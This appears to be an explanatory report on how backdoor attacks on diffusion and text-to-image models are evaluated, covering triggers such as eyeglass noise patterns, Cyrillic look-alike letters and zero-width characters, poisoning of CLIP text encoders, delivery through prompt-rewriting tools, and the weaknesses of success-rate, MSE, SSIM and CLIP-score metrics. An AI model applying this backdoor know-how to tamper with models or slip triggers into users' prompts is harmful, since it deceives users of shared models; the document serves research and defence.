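# Standardized evaluation of backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image models

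## What is a backdoor in an image generator?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model works normally, but when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it does something the attacker chose in advance. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A classifier with a backdoor might label every photograph correctly except those with a certain coloured patch in one corner. In an image generator, the backdoor changes the picture that the model produces. For example, a request for boats that contains the trigger might produce a picture of a pop singer.

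The image generators in this report are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. A trigger can be placed in that noise or in the written prompt.

### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard version, usually shortened to DDPM. Training starts from the finished picture and works towards noise. Take a training picture x_0, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values. The forward process adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve), then a little more, for T steps; Ho and colleagues used 1,000. Nobody has to carry out these steps one by one, because the result after any number t of them has a simple form:

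x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a sample of pure noise the same size as the picture, and ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. If step s adds noise of variance β_s, then ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over the first t steps. Ho and colleagues let β rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the weight on the picture, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.95 after 100 steps, 0.28 after 500 and 0.006 after 1,000, when x_t is almost entirely noise.

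A neural network takes the noisy picture x_t and the step number t and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the noise in the picture. Each training iteration picks a picture, a step t and noise ε at random, mixes them using the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

Generation then runs the other way. The sampler, which is the procedure that carries out the denoising steps, begins with pure noise x_T and repeats

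x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

where α_t is 1 − β_t. In words: subtract a scaled share of the estimated noise, rescale, and add a smaller dose of fresh noise z, whose size σ_t sets. After the last step a new picture remains, in the manner of the training set. A model that works like this, with noise as its only input, is an unconditional model. If its training pictures were faces, it makes faces.

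The network and the sampler are separate. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed that one trained network can run with a family of samplers without retraining. Their own sampler, DDIM, skips most of the steps and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. This speed matters for testing because evaluations of generators tend to need tens of thousands of images, and Song and colleagues reported that generating 50,000 DDPM images of only 32 by 32 pixels took around 20 hours on one graphics card.

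DDIM also sets σ_t to zero, so it adds no noise after the start. The starting noise alone then determines the final image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). In DDPM, the fresh noise added during sampling also affects the image. A backdoor score therefore applies to a network and sampler together, and may change if the sampler changes.

### How a prompt gets in

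A text-to-image model is a diffusion model that also receives a written prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that most prompt-based attacks use. This design adds two things to the scheme above.

One is compression, in which a separate network reduces each picture to a much smaller array of numbers. All the noising and denoising happens in that compressed space, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. The starting noise is therefore in the compressed space too.

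The other is the route for the text. A text encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and turns them into lists of numbers, the embeddings. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model whose makers trained it to match pictures with their captions. The embeddings then enter the denoising network through layers that perform cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

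The queries Q come from the half-finished image, while the keys K and values V come from the text embeddings; d is the length of the vectors. For each position in the image, the layer computes how strongly the features there correlate with each token. It then returns a blend of the token values weighted by those correlations, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. For example, a patch that is turning into fur can draw heavily on the token "dog" and hardly at all on "lake".

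The denoising network receives only the encoder's numbers, not the text of the prompt, so it cannot detect when those numbers represent something other than what the user typed.

### Trigger, target and poisoning rate

The best-known noise trigger is a pair of eyeglasses. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) uses a method called BadDiffusion to put a backdoor in an unconditional model that generates celebrity faces. The model still makes faces from ordinary starting noise. When someone adds a faint pattern of eyeglasses to that noise, the model makes one particular picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looks like. The attack changes how the model learns to denoise, but the sampler is the same for the faces and the cat at run time. The only difference is whether the starting noise is centred on zero or on the trigger pattern.

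A text trigger can be as short as a single character. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) used look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic o, which looks identical to the Latin o but is stored as a different character. In one example, a prompt asks for boats on a lake with one o in Cyrillic, and Stable Diffusion produces images of the singer Rick Astley. Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder, which turned the prompt with the Cyrillic letter into the embedding of a different description. The rest of the system, which was unmodified, then drew that description.

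Text triggers can be unusual characters or ordinary phrases. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests detectors against attacks whose triggers include the Cyrillic o, an invisible zero-width character, the sentence "I like this photo." and the word pairs "beautiful cat" and "cool car". A user could easily type either word pair and set off the backdoor by accident, unlike a trigger that no innocent prompt would contain.

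The target is whatever the attacker wants to appear when the trigger is present. The cat is the simplest kind of target, a single fixed image. In other attacks, the target is a class of pictures, a patch, an object or a style.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the backdoor. At a rate of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures, 5,000 examples would pair the trigger with the target. The rate roughly indicates how much data an attacker had to tamper with, but it does not exist for every attack. Struppek and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a text encoder on captions and needed no poisoned pictures. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks and four defences under common conditions, lists a percentage for attacks with a fixed target image and a count of examples, from zero to 51,200,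 for the others, so comparing the two requires care.

### Who the attacker is supposed to be

Papers on backdoors state a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the victim will check. The usual one for image generators goes back to Chou and colleagues. In it, a user downloads a ready-made diffusion model from an online repository, where it is described as trained on a certain dataset. The user generates some images and checks their quality, typically with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and reference images, where lower is better. The user accepts the model if the images are about as good as the description led them to expect.

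The attacker controls the training data, objective and settings. They may start from a clean public model and fine-tune it, which takes far less compute than training a new one. They publish the model once the images it generates with the trigger are close enough to the target and its ordinary images are as good as advertised.

This scenario is plausible. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in their survey, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, that people share finished models widely on open platforms such as Hugging Face, which makes a manipulated copy easy to spread. Struppek and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies only a tampered text encoder, perhaps from a web address that resembles the real one. Systems that borrow a text encoder mostly use it unchanged, so the backdoor usually does not have to survive further training.

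The user's quality check cannot expose the backdoor, however many images it covers, because the random starting noise and ordinary prompts it uses don't contain the trigger. The exception is triggers that are ordinary phrases, such as "beautiful cat".

### What the trigger requires at run time

For the attack to work, somebody has to plant the backdoor and then present the trigger. The two kinds of trigger differ sharply in this second step.

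To use a noise trigger, someone must control the starting noise. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the widely used Diffusers software, the program generates this noise from a different random seed on each run unless the user fixes the seed. The user can also supply a prepared array of noise through an optional input that Hugging Face documents as "latents". Hosted services give customers less control. In Black Forest Labs' *generate an image with flux1 [dev]*, the inputs include a prompt, an image, a size, a number of steps and a seed. Cloudflare describes similar inputs for the newer FLUX.2 pro.

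A seed controls the initial noise, as Xu, Zhang and Shi note in a study of how seeds affect images, but it only selects one ordinary random draw and can't add a chosen pattern such as a pair of eyeglasses. An attacker couldn't search for a seed whose noise happens to contain the trigger either, unless the trigger were tiny. Suppose the trigger shifts 300 of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by half a standard deviation each. For ordinary noise to match that pattern as strongly, its match would have to be almost nine standard deviations above average, which is too rare for any practical search to find.

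Some attacks require even more access. *TrojDiff* (2023), another attack on unconditional models, assumes the attacker can design a special sampling procedure for triggered noise, so the attacker must also be able to modify the sampling software.

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that noise-triggered attacks have "little practical value", however well the trigger is hidden, because an attacker cannot reach the starting noise on a victim's machine. They make an exception for backdoors that can also activate naturally at a rate the attacker controls. They were arguing for their own attack, which needs no such access, but the objection seems right for a stranger's computer or a hosted service. It is weaker where the model takes a picture as input. Chou and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which the model repairs a damaged picture, and there the trigger can arrive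 with the picture. Noise triggers are still convenient to study because, with no prompt and one fixed target image, a researcher can compare output and target pixel by pixel.

A text trigger is much easier to deliver, because the prompt is the one input that every user supplies. The attacker only has to get a few characters into it. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes two ways this can happen: people copy prompts from untrusted sources, and tools that rewrite or "enhance" prompts can insert a rare string that the user never sees. Struppek and colleagues likewise suggest that an attacker could offer a malicious prompt tool. Automatic prompt rewriting is now common, and Black Forest Labs offers a setting for it. But a rewriting step that the attacker does not control might just as well remove the trigger, so this route is plausible rather than certain.

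### What a test has to measure

Suppose that a tester knows the trigger and the target. Any useful test of the backdoor then has to establish three things.

Target fidelity is how closely the triggered outputs match what the attacker wanted. For the face model, the tester generates many images from noise containing the eyeglasses and compares each one with the cat. Clean quality is how good the images are when no trigger is present, preferably compared with images from the same model before the tampering. Trigger specificity is the degree to which only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. The tester can check whether eyeglasses at half the size also produce the cat, or whether a Greek o, which looks the same as the other two, also produces Rick Astley.

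Measuring only the first two doesn't show whether other patterns also trigger the backdoor. Suppose a face model outputs the cat for any visible pattern in the starting noise. It does well with both the exact eyeglasses and pure noise, so a test that uses only those two inputs would score it the same as a model that responds to the eyeglasses alone.

The field's terms make this gap harder to see. Chou and colleagues use "specificity" for how closely triggered images match the target, and "utility" for image quality without the trigger. Lin and colleagues follow them with "model specificity" and "model utility", but their specificity also covers how much of the rest of the prompt survives in a triggered image. Neither paper uses the word as medicine does, where a specific test stays negative in healthy people, so high specificity does not mean that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger.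 When the target is a fixed image, a broken model that turned every input into the cat would score perfectly on specificity in both papers.

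## Why does the attack success rate used for classifiers not carry over?

Papers often sum up how well a backdoor works in one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). It comes from research on classifiers. A tester adds the trigger to a set of test pictures and counts how many of them the model assigns to the attacker's label:

ASR = (triggered inputs that get the target label) / (all triggered inputs)

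Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The tester puts the trigger on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and the model labels 970 of them as speed limit signs, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 97 per cent. The tester excludes photographs of actual speed limit signs because a clean model would give them that label anyway.

Papers on image generators print an ASR too, but what it counts changes from paper to paper.

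### What a label settles

A classifier's ASR is easy to agree on. The model outputs one label from a fixed list, and that label either is the target or isn't, so nobody has to interpret it. The same picture also gets the same label every time, so two laboratories that test one model on the same pictures will get the same rate.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models, explains why the method could not use the attack success rate. Detectors for classifiers often reconstruct a likely trigger, stamp it on clean pictures and flag the model if, say, more than 90 per cent of the labels flip. A diffusion model has no labels to flip, and the defender doesn't know the target image. Someone evaluating a known attack knows the target but still has no labels.

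What a generator outputs is pixels, and whether those pixels amount to a cat is for someone or something outside the model to decide. The picture also changes with the starting noise. One triggered prompt may give a cat with one seed and a dog with the next, so a prompt has a probability of success where a classifier's input has a plain yes or no. A test of 100 images could use 100 prompts with one seed each or ten prompts with ten seeds each, and the version with ten prompts says much less about how the attack fares on prompts in general. (An unconditional model with the DDIM sampler is an exception, since its starting noise fixes the output.)

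An attack can also partly succeed. The picture may contain a blurred cat, a dog with a cat's ears, or a cat next to the dog it was supposed to replace.

A classifier outputs only a label, but a generated image also contains details that the attack was not meant to change, and the attack success rate (ASR) does not measure whether they survive. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a backdoor that turns dogs into cats with the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella". If the model draws a cat on a sofa, the attack has produced its target, but the user may well notice that the umbrella is missing. Lin and colleagues therefore report a preservation success rate (PSR), the share of the prompt's other details that survive in the triggered image. In their dog-to-cat test, the text-encoder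 attack by Struppek and colleagues had an ASR of 96.8 per cent and a PSR of 5.5 per cent, meaning that it nearly always produced the cat but lost almost all the other details.

### What the attacker can ask for

The definition of a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Lin and colleagues sort the targets in their benchmark into five types: a fixed image, an added patch, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. *TrojDiff* has three: a class in the training data, a class outside it, and a single image. The single image is the same as the fixed image, so the two lists contain seven kinds of target in total.

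| Target | Example | What a success would be |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | One picture of Mickey Mouse | The output is a near-copy of that picture |
| Added patch | A small picture in the top-left corner | The patch is there and the rest follows the prompt |
| Added object | "Dog" gives a dog and a zebra | The zebra appears and the dog stays |
| Replaced object | "Dog" gives a cat | A cat appears, no dog does, and the scene is intact |
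| Added style | Black-and-white photograph | The style changes and the contents don't |
| In-domain class | A model trained on CIFAR-10 makes horses | Any convincing horse |
| Out-of-domain class | The same model makes handwritten eights | Any convincing eight |

Only the fixed image has a single right answer that a tester can check pixel by pixel. A patch comes close, since the tester knows where it should be and what it should look like. Zhai and colleagues compare just that region with the intended patch. This comparison is harder when the patch is a faint overlay on the whole picture, which Lin and colleagues also class as a patch. For each of the other five targets, countless different pictures would count as a successful attack.

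A further problem is that a clean model can produce an in-domain target class without a trigger. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, one of them horses, so a clean model should produce a horse about a tenth of the time. An attack success rate of 10 per cent for horses would mean that the trigger had no effect. For handwritten eights, the clean rate is close to zero. Styles fall in between, because some ordinary prompts produce black-and-white photographs without a trigger. Classifier testers avoid this problem by excluding images that already belong to the target class, but generator testers have to run a clean model on the same inputs and report both rates.

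### Who does the counting

*TrojDiff* uses separately trained classifiers to label the outputs for its two class targets. The classifier for horses labels 93.36 per cent of all CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but only 90.0 per cent of the real test horses. When the attack used a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger on a DDPM, this classifier labelled 90.1 per cent of the outputs as horses. The outputs were therefore recognised about as often as real photographs of horses, so the 90.1 per cent does not mean that the attack failed one time in ten, as it would for an attack on a classifier.

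On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the classifier used to judge the outputs is weaker, with a test accuracy of 80.24 per cent. The target is a smiling face with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth. The attack scored 96.9 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for real faces of that kind. *TrojDiff* attributes this to the outputs being closer to the training data than the test pictures are. The generator may also produce mostly typical faces, which would be easier to classify. In either case, the percentage depends on the classifier as well as the backdoor.

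The same paper also measures attack precision, the share of outputs that fall within the region of image-feature space that real target images occupy. With the DDIM sampler and the Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10, the generated eights had an ASR of 97.6 per cent but an attack precision of 65.2 per cent, although both measure the fraction of generated images that hit the target.

Zhai and colleagues use yet another measure of success. Their attack, BadT2I, has patch, object and style versions, and they trained a classifier for each to detect whether an image had been tampered with. The attack success rates were 88.5 to 98.8 per cent for three patches, 65.8 per cent for turning dogs into cats, 73.0 per cent for turning motorbikes into bicycles, and 60.1 to 75.7 per cent for three styles. Lin and colleagues object that training a new classifier for every target is slow and inflexible. Other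 researchers also cannot reproduce the rates without the same classifiers.

EvilEdit, which introduces an attack that rewrites cross-attention weights, measures the attack's success rate with a pretrained classifier called ViT. This avoids training a new classifier, but ViT's labels come from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and don't match the attack's targets well. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds but no general "dog" label, so the tester must decide which labels to accept. ViT also gives each picture only one label, so when the target is a cat, a picture of a cat in an umbrella may be labeled "umbrella" and counted as a failure.

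Lin and colleagues used ViT to classify ordinary images of dogs, generated with no trigger in the prompt. It labelled only 48.5 to 54.0 per cent of them as dogs, depending on which of five attacks had altered the model that generated them. If ViT misses about half of ordinary dogs, it probably misses many cats too, especially small ones in busy scenes. That would favour an attack like the one by Struppek and colleagues, which discards the scene and had a ViT score of 95.4 per cent.

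Other papers measure success without a classifier. When the target is a fixed image, *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a success if its mean squared error from the target is below 0.05, while *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) uses a threshold of 0.01. Lin and colleagues ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, a yes-or-no question about each image. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, reports one ASR from CLIP and another from GPT-4o.

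CLIP and GPT-4o give similar ASRs for many attacks, but not all. Chew and colleagues tested a backdoor that uses Textual Inversion, a technique for adding new words to a model's vocabulary. On long prompts with no defence, they measured an ASR of 21 per cent with CLIP and 42 per cent with GPT-4o. On short prompts, after a defence called T2IShield was applied, the ASR was 93 per cent with CLIP and 38 per cent with GPT-4o. Because the gap changes direction, there is no simple way to convert one rate into the other.

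### One hundred images, three rates

As a hypothetical example, suppose we add the trigger for the dog-to-cat backdoor to the prompt about the dog in the umbrella and generate 100 images with different seeds. The images fall into four groups, and we score all of them with three methods. The first is a classifier that gives each image a single label. The second checks only whether the image contains a cat. The third is the strictest and requires a cat, no dog, and the umbrella.

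| What the images show | Number | Single-label classifier | Any cat | Cat, no dog, umbrella intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large cat, no umbrella | 30 | Success | Success | Failure |
| A small cat in an umbrella | 35 | Failure ("umbrella") | Success | Success |
| A cat and a dog in an umbrella | 15 | Failure (a dog breed) | Success | Failure |
| A dog in an umbrella | 20 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
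| **ASR** | **100** | **30%** | **80%** | **35%** |

All three rates are valid measures of how often the attack worked. The 30 and 35 per cent rates count entirely different images, even though the figures are close. If the attacker changed the method so that the umbrella stayed in the image more often, the strict rate would rise and the classifier's rate might fall.

Even for one target in one benchmark, the choice of judge can reverse the order of two attacks. In the dog-to-cat test by Lin and colleagues, with ViT as the judge, EvilEdit scored 37.1 per cent, behind the 43.3 per cent of an attack based on DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model about a particular subject. With GPT-4o as the judge, EvilEdit scored 61.1 per cent and the DreamBooth attack 51.3 per cent.

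The prompts matter at least as much. Chew and colleagues measured an ASR of 100 per cent for EvilEdit on short prompts of the form "a photo of" plus the trigger, but only 0 to 5 per cent on captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. They suggest that in a longer prompt the trigger has to compete with more words for the model's attention. In the captions they print, the trigger also comes at the end of a sentence about something else, which is a harder setting than a prompt about the object in question. EvilEdit's ASR therefore ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the paper and the prompts.

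Copying an attack success rate (ASR) from one paper into another is risky. *Personalization as a Shortcut* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports an ASR of 99.3 per cent for its own attack and 69.4 per cent for BadT2I. The second figure is exactly the mean of the two object rates that Zhai and colleagues had published for BadT2I. But the two papers tested different objects. One of the newer backdoors swaps a car for a backpack, which a classifier trained on cats and dogs could not have counted. Lin and colleagues later ran both methods on the same dog-to-cat swap. The personalization attack still scored higher, but the rates were much lower than the published ones. Measured with ViT, they were 76.3 and 43.3 per cent for two versions of the personalization attack and 24.8 per cent for BadT2I.

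### The case for keeping the name

An attack success rate is still useful for generators because it shows how often an attack works, which an average does not. A backdoor that produces 100 near misses can have the same average pixel error as a very different one that produces 90 perfect copies of the target and ten unrelated pictures.

An ASR is meaningful if the paper specifies how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a fixed target image, state their threshold, and report the number of images and a confidence interval. After their defence, none of the 3,072 triggered images in each CIFAR-10 test matched the target, which puts the upper end of the 95 per cent interval at 0.125 per cent. What they counted is clear, even if someone might prefer a stricter threshold. For objects and styles, a paper would also need to state the prompts, the number of seeds, the exact question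 or list of accepted labels, and the rate for a clean model.

Attack success rates should be compared only between backdoors with the same kind of target. Lin and colleagues say this of most of their own scores, except FID and LPIPS, which they use to assess images made without the trigger. For the BadT2I attack, Zhai and colleagues reported that turning pictures black and white worked 75.7 per cent of the time and turning dogs into cats 65.8 per cent, so the style change looks only slightly easier. Lin and colleagues, using GPT-4o to judge the images, got 91.3 per cent for the style change and 40.3 per cent for the swap. They infer that a backdoor is easier to plant when its target doesn't conflict with what the prompt asks for. That may be right, but checking whether a picture is black and white is also easier than checking whether it shows a cat, and the two papers used different versions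 of Stable Diffusion, so the rates alone can't show whether the target was easier or the test more lenient.

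## How is closeness to the attacker's target measured?

When the target is a fixed image, papers mostly measure closeness with mean squared error (MSE) and structural similarity (SSIM). Targets defined by an image class or a text description need other measures.

### Mean squared error

Call the target y and the output ŷ, each a list of n pixel values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 3,072. The mean squared error is

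MSE(y, ŷ) = (1/n) · Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)²

An exact copy has an MSE of 0, but any other score depends on the scale of the pixel values. Some software uses values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while diffusion models usually use values from −1 to 1. Converting from the first scale to the second turns each value x into 2x − 1, which doubles every difference and multiplies the MSE by four. The same pictures could therefore score 0.02 in one paper and 0.08 in another. On the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, they would score about 1,300.

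Papers should therefore state the scale, but some don't. *TrojDiff* says that pixel values inside the model run from about −1 to 1, but does not give the scale behind its MSE scores. Sometimes a reader can work it out. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) extend their BadDiffusion attack to more samplers and to text prompts, and their best results repeatedly include an MSE of 0.00000384. This is the square of 1/510, which is half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file if white is 1. The scale is therefore probably 0 to 1, and these outputs matched the target to within rounding.

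MSE treats every pixel separately, so a perfect copy of the target shifted by two pixels can score badly, even though anyone would recognise it. A small but obvious defect, meanwhile, barely raises the MSE. In one variant of the attack in *TrojDiff*, a grey patch remained in the corner of the outputs. The MSE rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024, which is still low enough to pass as a near-copy in most tests.

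An output can also have a low MSE without showing the target. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) compares its attack, also called TooBad, with two older ones, using a picture of a hat as the target. At poisoning rates of 3 per cent or less, the two older attacks failed and the models produced black images with random artefacts. These images had "abnormally low MSE and high SSIM", so Truong and Le removed their scores from the table.

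### Structural similarity

SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed in 2004, compares the two pictures one small window at a time. For a window x in one picture and the same window y in the other,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, and σ_xy the covariance of the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The picture's score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

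The μ terms compare brightness and the σ terms compare patterns. SSIM falls only slightly when brightness changes evenly, but it falls sharply when plain areas contain faint noise. For example, if the target has a flat grey background with pixel values of 0.5 and the output is brighter by 0.1 everywhere, the MSE is 0.01 and SSIM is 0.98. If the output instead has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is hard to see, the MSE is only 0.0009 but SSIM is 0.5.

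MSE and SSIM can therefore rank outputs differently. In one test by Chou and colleagues, the original DDPM sampler had an MSE of 0.000235 and an SSIM of 0.997. A faster sampler, UniPC, had a better MSE of 0.000130 but a worse SSIM of 0.976. A few complete misses among near-perfect copies would explain the DDPM scores, and faint noise in most outputs would explain the UniPC scores.

Like MSE, SSIM penalises shifted copies and doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the target. Wang and colleagues designed it for greyscale images, so papers need to explain how they apply it to colour images.

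### Why an average can mislead

Lin and colleagues report a mean MSE of 0.0200 for BadDiffusion with a picture of a cat as the target, but they give no success rate for fixed-image targets. The mean alone doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. If an exact copy scored 0 and a complete miss scored 0.25, a model that produced exact copies 92% of the time and complete misses 8% of the time would have a mean of 0.02, and so would a model whose outputs all scored 0.02.

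| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 triggered outputs | 92 exact copies, 8 unrelated pictures | 100 blurred copies |
| MSE of each output | 0 or 0.25 | 0.02 |
| **Mean MSE** | **0.02** | **0.02** |
| Median MSE | 0 | 0.02 |
| Share with MSE below 0.01 | 92% | 0% |
| Share with MSE below 0.05 | 92% | 100% |

On the 0 to 1 scale, an MSE of 0.02 means a typical pixel is off by about 14 per cent of the range from black to white. The blur in model B would be visible, but the picture could still be easy to recognise. An attacker would prefer model B to make the cat appear every time, or model A to get exact copies.

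The value of 0.25 for a miss is realistic for some targets. Chou and colleagues also tested models without a backdoor on noise that contained the trigger. The average MSE from the target was 0.241 for a hat, 0.338 for a shoe and 0.106 for the "Corner" target. If every other output matched the target exactly, a mean MSE of 0.02 would mean that the attack missed 8 per cent of the time for the hat, 6 per cent for the shoe and 19 per cent for Corner. A lower MSE on one target than on another therefore doesn't show that the attack worked better.

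A mean score does not show how results vary between outputs or between runs. For one of their backdoored models, with the hat as target, a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and the PNDM sampler, the mean MSE was 0.0241 and the mean SSIM was 0.870. If every output was either an exact copy or a complete miss, the MSE implies 10 per cent misses and the SSIM implies 13 per cent. These estimates are close enough that a mixture of hits and misses seems likely. But the scores are also averages over three runs, so two runs may have worked perfectly while the third missed about 30 per cent of the time.

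### Counting the images that come close

The remedy is to report how the scores are spread, for example in a histogram, or to count how many outputs fall below a stated threshold φ:

Success rate = (number of triggered outputs with MSE below φ) / (number of triggered outputs)

Chou and colleagues report this count alongside the mean and call it the "MSE threshold", but their definition gives no value for φ. An and colleagues adopt the measure for Elijah with "a pre-defined threshold", also without giving its value. Truong and Le count outputs that match the target "with low distance" and put the exact criterion in an appendix. The clearest values are the two from the previous section, 0.05 in *DiffSafeMerge* and 0.01 in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. As the table shows, switching between them can reverse the order of two models.

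A fixed threshold is also stricter for some targets than for others. On the 0 to 1 scale, a threshold of 0.05 is about 15 per cent of the score for a complete miss when the target is the shoe, but almost half of it when the target is Corner.

The threshold matters more when more outputs fall between near-perfect copies of the target and unrelated pictures. If none do, almost any threshold gives the same success rate. This is probably true of most of the results for Elijah, where removing the backdoor cut the success rate by 99 per cent on average and SSIM by 97 per cent. An and colleagues used 2,048 images per model, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points at a success rate of 90 per cent. Changing the threshold can shift the rate by much more than that.

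Other results are less clear. Truong and Le tested VillanDiffusion with the hat target at a 5 per cent poisoning rate and found a success rate of 38 per cent and a mean MSE of 0.0825. Even if the successes contributed nothing to that mean, the failures averaged at most 0.13, about half the score of a complete miss. Many may have been half-formed hats, or black images like those from the failed attacks. If they were half-formed hats, a looser threshold could have raised the success rate considerably.

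At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, TooBad did better than VillanDiffusion on two measures and worse on a third. Its success rate was 99 per cent against 96 per cent, and its MSE was 0.0023 against 0.0043, but its SSIM was lower, at 0.961 against 0.986. Truong and Le nevertheless write that it did better on every metric. TooBad seems to have produced the target more often but copied it less exactly.

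Readers can also check a success rate against the mean MSE. In a test on a different type of diffusion model, Truong and Le report a success rate of 70 per cent for VillanDiffusion and a mean MSE of 0.428. On the 0 to 1 scale, no MSE can exceed 1, so the 30 per cent of failures can add at most 0.30 to the mean. The successes must add at least the other 0.128, so their average MSE must be at least 0.18, not far below the 0.241 of a complete miss. Either the threshold was very loose, the pixel values were on another scale, or the table contains an error.

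### When the target is a class

When the target is a class, such as horses or handwritten eights, *TrojDiff* combines the classifier-based attack success rate (ASR) from the previous section with attack precision, which measures how many outputs resemble real members of the class.

Attack precision adapts a measure that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published in 2019. A neural network first turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, so that similar pictures lie close together. Around each real picture of the target class, the method draws a sphere that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. A generated picture counts if it falls inside at least one sphere:

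Attack precision = (outputs inside at least one sphere) / (all triggered outputs)

Even real pictures don't score 100 per cent. *TrojDiff* draws the spheres around training pictures and then checks how many real test pictures fall inside. Only 73.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test horses and 77.0 per cent of the test eights did. An attack precision of 75 per cent is therefore about what real pictures score.

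Both measures are necessary because a classifier only chooses between classes. The digit classifier picks one of ten digits, so a smudged or discoloured eight still counts as an eight if it looks even less like the other nine. The eights from the previous section, made with the DDIM sampler and the Hello Kitty trigger, had an ASR of 97.6 per cent but an attack precision of only 65.2 per cent. The same attack with the DDPM sampler scored 99.3 and 75.5 per cent, so switching from DDPM to DDIM made the eights much less like real ones but barely changed the ASR.

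A picture can also lie close to real horses in feature space without being a clear horse. With a white square as the trigger and the DDIM sampler, the generated horses had an attack precision of 76.9 per cent, slightly higher than for real test horses. But the classifier labelled only 81.5 per cent of them as horses, compared with 90.0 per cent of the real ones.

Neither measure checks variety, so a model that produced the same convincing horse 10,000 times could score 100 per cent on both. *TrojDiff* measures the variety of ordinary outputs using recall, the share of real pictures that resemble at least one generated picture. It does not report recall for triggered outputs, which would show whether the model had learned a whole class or only a handful of pictures.

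### When the target is a description

For a target that the attacker describes in words, such as a cat in place of a dog, Lin and colleagues report a target CLIP score. CLIP turns both the image and the target text into lists of numbers, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a better match. Lin and colleagues report scores mostly in the twenties, which look like cosines multiplied by 100. Other papers may use a different factor. The original CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the cosine by 2.5.

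In practice, the scores occupy only a small part of the possible range. Lin and colleagues also compared images made without a trigger with the prompts used to make them, which gives a rough idea of what a good match scores. For eight of the nine backdoored models in their object, patch and style tests, the average was between 24.4 and 27.4. The ninth model was badly damaged, and GPT-4o found only 19 per cent of the requested details in its images, but it still scored 13.9. This suggests that about 13 points separate a good match from a very poor one, though the estimate is rough because the ninth model's images did contain some of the details.

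Small differences within that range are hard to interpret. In the dog-to-cat test, BadT2I had a target CLIP score of 24.9, slightly better than the 23.9 of the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues, but GPT-4o found the cat less than half as often in the BadT2I images. Of two attacks that turn pictures black and white, the one with the higher score (27.5 against 24.0) also had the lower success rate (91.3 against 96.3 per cent).

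The likely reason is that the score covers the whole description. If the target text is "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella", a picture of a dog in an umbrella matches everything except the animal, while a picture of a cat on a plain background lacks the umbrella. Losing details like the umbrella would have lowered the score of the attack by Struppek and colleagues even though the cat was there.

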